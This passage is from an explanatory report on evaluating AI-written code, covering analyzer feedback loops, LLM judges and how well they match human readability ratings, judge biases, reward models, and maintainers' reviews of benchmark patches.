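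Kadam also compared the techniques on four measures that the analyzers do not compute: Cognitive Complexity, the judge's rating, and two benchmarks that test whether a program is both correct and secure. Across these measures and four models, the loop was clearly better than best-of-four in only one of 16 comparisons. Results were similar for the Gemma 4 models trained by reinforcement, as described earlier, and for those trained on clean solutions or on pairs of better and worse programs. Each training method reduced warnings further than best-of-four alone did, but was clearly better in at most one of eight comparisons on the other measures.

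Best-of-four did well against five techniques that use no analyzer feedback: asking for quality in the prompt, planning first, self-criticism, review by a second model, and retrieving style guides and secure examples. Each clearly beat best-of-four in at most three of the 16 comparisons and clearly lost in four to nine, and the rest showed no clear difference. In a wider test of 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, one clearly beat best-of-n on its main target, compared with about two expected by chance alone, and 22 were clearly worse.

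The loop may also have made some programs less correct. On HumanEval+, its pass rate was about 8 percentage points lower than that of best-of-four for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B. On contests held after the models' training, no technique made a clear difference. The models may have seen HumanEval+ solutions in training, or their scores may have started so close to perfect that they had little room to rise.

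The experiment has several limitations. SonarQube, which counted the warnings, also imports reports from Pylint and Bandit, the tools that guided both the loop and the selection. The experiment matched the techniques on calls rather than tokens, and the iterative ones often stopped early, using about 60 per cent of their allowance on average. The maintainability measures include programs that fail their tests. Claude Opus 5.5 rated code from every model, including its own, although a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also preferred best-of-four to the loop on three of the four models.

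Human ratings do not confirm the judges' preference. Kadam and a colleague at the same company, who did not know which technique had produced the code, rated the loop's code 0.14 points below that of best-of-four, with a margin of error of about 0.26. This result is consistent with a small advantage for the loop, of up to about 0.12 points, but not with one in proportion to the large fall in warnings.

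### How well language models match human ratings

A language model can assess whether a name fits what a function does, which a line count doesn't measure. In *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes a language model a better judge of readability. In their benchmark, CoReEval, ten language models rate 656 code snippets that people had already rated for earlier studies.

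The correlation between the models' scores and the human ratings was 0.25 in Java, 0.02 in Python and 0.00 in CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. For Scalabrino's static readability model, it was 0.31 in Java, the only language where the researchers could use that model. For comparison, Sergeyuk and colleagues note that one person's ratings typically correlate with the average at about 0.5.

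The static model's small lead should not count for much, because Scalabrino and colleagues trained it on ratings from the same three collections of Java code, so its training data probably included many of the ratings it was tested on. The near-zero result for Python may partly reflect a lack of variety, since people considered fewer than 2 per cent of the Python snippets unreadable. Lack of variety can't explain the result for CUDA, where people considered 31 per cent of the snippets unreadable and the judges still failed to match their ranking. Across all snippets, the judges rated 65 per cent readable, compared with 44 per cent for the human raters.

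Six of the ten judges in CoReEval were small models, and all ten are now old. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models on 124 of the Java snippets, each rated by nine students. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

The students agreed with one another at only 0.23. Mistral Large, the best large judge in the original study, agreed with their median rating at 0.28, which makes it look better than a human. But a median of nine ratings is steadier than any single rating and therefore easier to match. When He and colleagues compared each student with the median of the other eight, agreement rose to 0.40. That is the fairer standard for a judge:

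| Judge | Agreement with the median rating |
|---|---|
| One student, compared with the other eight | 0.40 |
| Mistral Large | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.17 |
| SE-Jury | 0.46 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.52 |

SE-Jury and CodeVisionary combine several judgements from GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model. Their lead over the single student could be due to chance, but both did better than the newer models working alone. The advantage did not carry over to every task. When SE-Jury judged how well developers' messages explained their code changes, its agreement with people was −0.04.

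Alpha is also lower when a judge puts programs in the right order but rates them all too high. The newer models' low alpha values may therefore come partly from inflated ratings, which matter less to a developer who only wants to pick the better of two programs.

Kadam got a much better result from Claude Opus 5.5, whose ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with Kadam's own on 440 programs. The judge and the human raters had similar written instructions, which described what each score meant. The programs also came from models of very different ability, which makes them easier to rank. Either fact could explain much of the difference, so a judge that did well in one study may not agree with a team's own reviewers.

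### Renamed variables and longer answers

*Beyond Passing Tests* cites work by Moon and colleagues in which every judge they tested changed its scores after edits that did not affect the program's behaviour, such as renaming variables or adding comments. Asking the judges to write tests first did not prevent this.

Whether such a change is a mistake depends on what the judge is meant to measure. Renaming `customer` to `x` does not affect whether `reserve` works, so a judge of correctness should ignore it, but a judge of readability should lower its score. Added comments are harder to assess because a useful comment helps a reader, while one that only repeats the code makes the program longer.

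Language-model judges can also favour the answer they see first, longer answers, or text from their own model. One study that Kadam cites found that judges preferred longer explanations of code where developers preferred shorter ones. Repeating the same request can also change the score, as it did in 9 to 15 per cent of the tests in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*.

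### Learned reward models and maintainers' rules

A learned reward model is a language model trained to score one program higher than another, usually from examples of people's preferences. It can judge finished code even if its scores aren't used to train the model that wrote it. *Themis* (2026) introduces a family of reward models and tests them on pairs of programs where one is preferable for its maintainability or security. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, picked the preferred program in 59 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the data set. Guessing would be right half the time, and most earlier reward models that output a single score did little better.

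Model size alone does not solve the problem. On the data set with the 59 per cent result, the smallest Themis model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 66 per cent. Even a perfectly accurate reward model would only reproduce the preferences in the data, which may not match those of a particular project's developers.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses each project's own standards instead. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what makes a change acceptable in their project. AI Beat (2026) lists the six things they assess: whether the change works, breaks existing features, is tidy, has sound tests, and stays within the task, and the quality of its code.

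Tests and language models check these criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each criterion has a weight, but failing any essential one brings the score to zero. A broken program therefore gets no credit for tidy code, whereas it could under the reward that Robeyns and Aitchison used. Epoch AI reports the average over five attempts.

Kadam had another language model rescore a third of the submissions, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the official ones. This suggests that the grading is consistent, but both graders were language models, so it does not show that the maintainers would agree with the scores.

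### What project maintainers would accept

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real problems in open-source projects. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions.

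Not all of these rejections were about maintainability. A summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, lists three reasons: poor code quality, breaking other code, and not doing what the change was supposed to do. A static metric might have caught some of the quality problems, but a tidy change can still break a feature elsewhere.

The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better. METR also cautions that the agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor could. The rejections therefore show that passing the tests was not enough for these maintainers, but they do not show that the agents could not write acceptable code.

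### What a held-out instrument can show

Maintainers' decisions can serve as a held-out measure, since neither training nor selection optimised for them. If a feedback loop reduces Pylint warnings and maintainers also accept more of its changes, the improvement probably extends beyond Pylint. If they accept no more than before, either the repairs made no practical difference or the study was too small to detect one.

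A second measure can overlap with the first even when it comes from another tool, so it is not necessarily held out. SonarQube, for example, relies on the Pylint and Bandit reports. Similarly, two language-model judges from different companies can share a bias, such as a preference for longer programs.

Suppose that 70 per cent of the variation in each judge's scores comes from program length and the rest is random error. The two sets of scores will have a correlation of 0.7, even if neither judge responds to quality at all. The partial correlation formula used earlier for complexity and defects exposes the problem. Each judge's correlation with length is √0.7, so the numerator becomes

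```
0.7 − √0.7 × √0.7 = 0
```

The agreement disappears when length is held fixed. Both judges would prefer a program padded with needless statements, and adding a third judge with the same preference would only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

Kadam's two judges had a rank correlation of 0.72 with each other, close to the figure in this example. There is better evidence for them than for the invented pair, because the scoring controlled for length and both judges' ratings correlated with human ratings. A developer without human ratings could still add harmless statements to some programs and see whether the scores rise.

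Comparing programs of equal length removes length bias, but people and language models may share other biases, such as a liking for familiar names or neat layout. Whether an attack on the running program succeeds, and how long a programmer takes to change the code, do not depend on a judge's impression of it. Kadam used security tests and attacks for this reason, but neither Kadam nor Blyth and colleagues timed programmers changing the resulting code.
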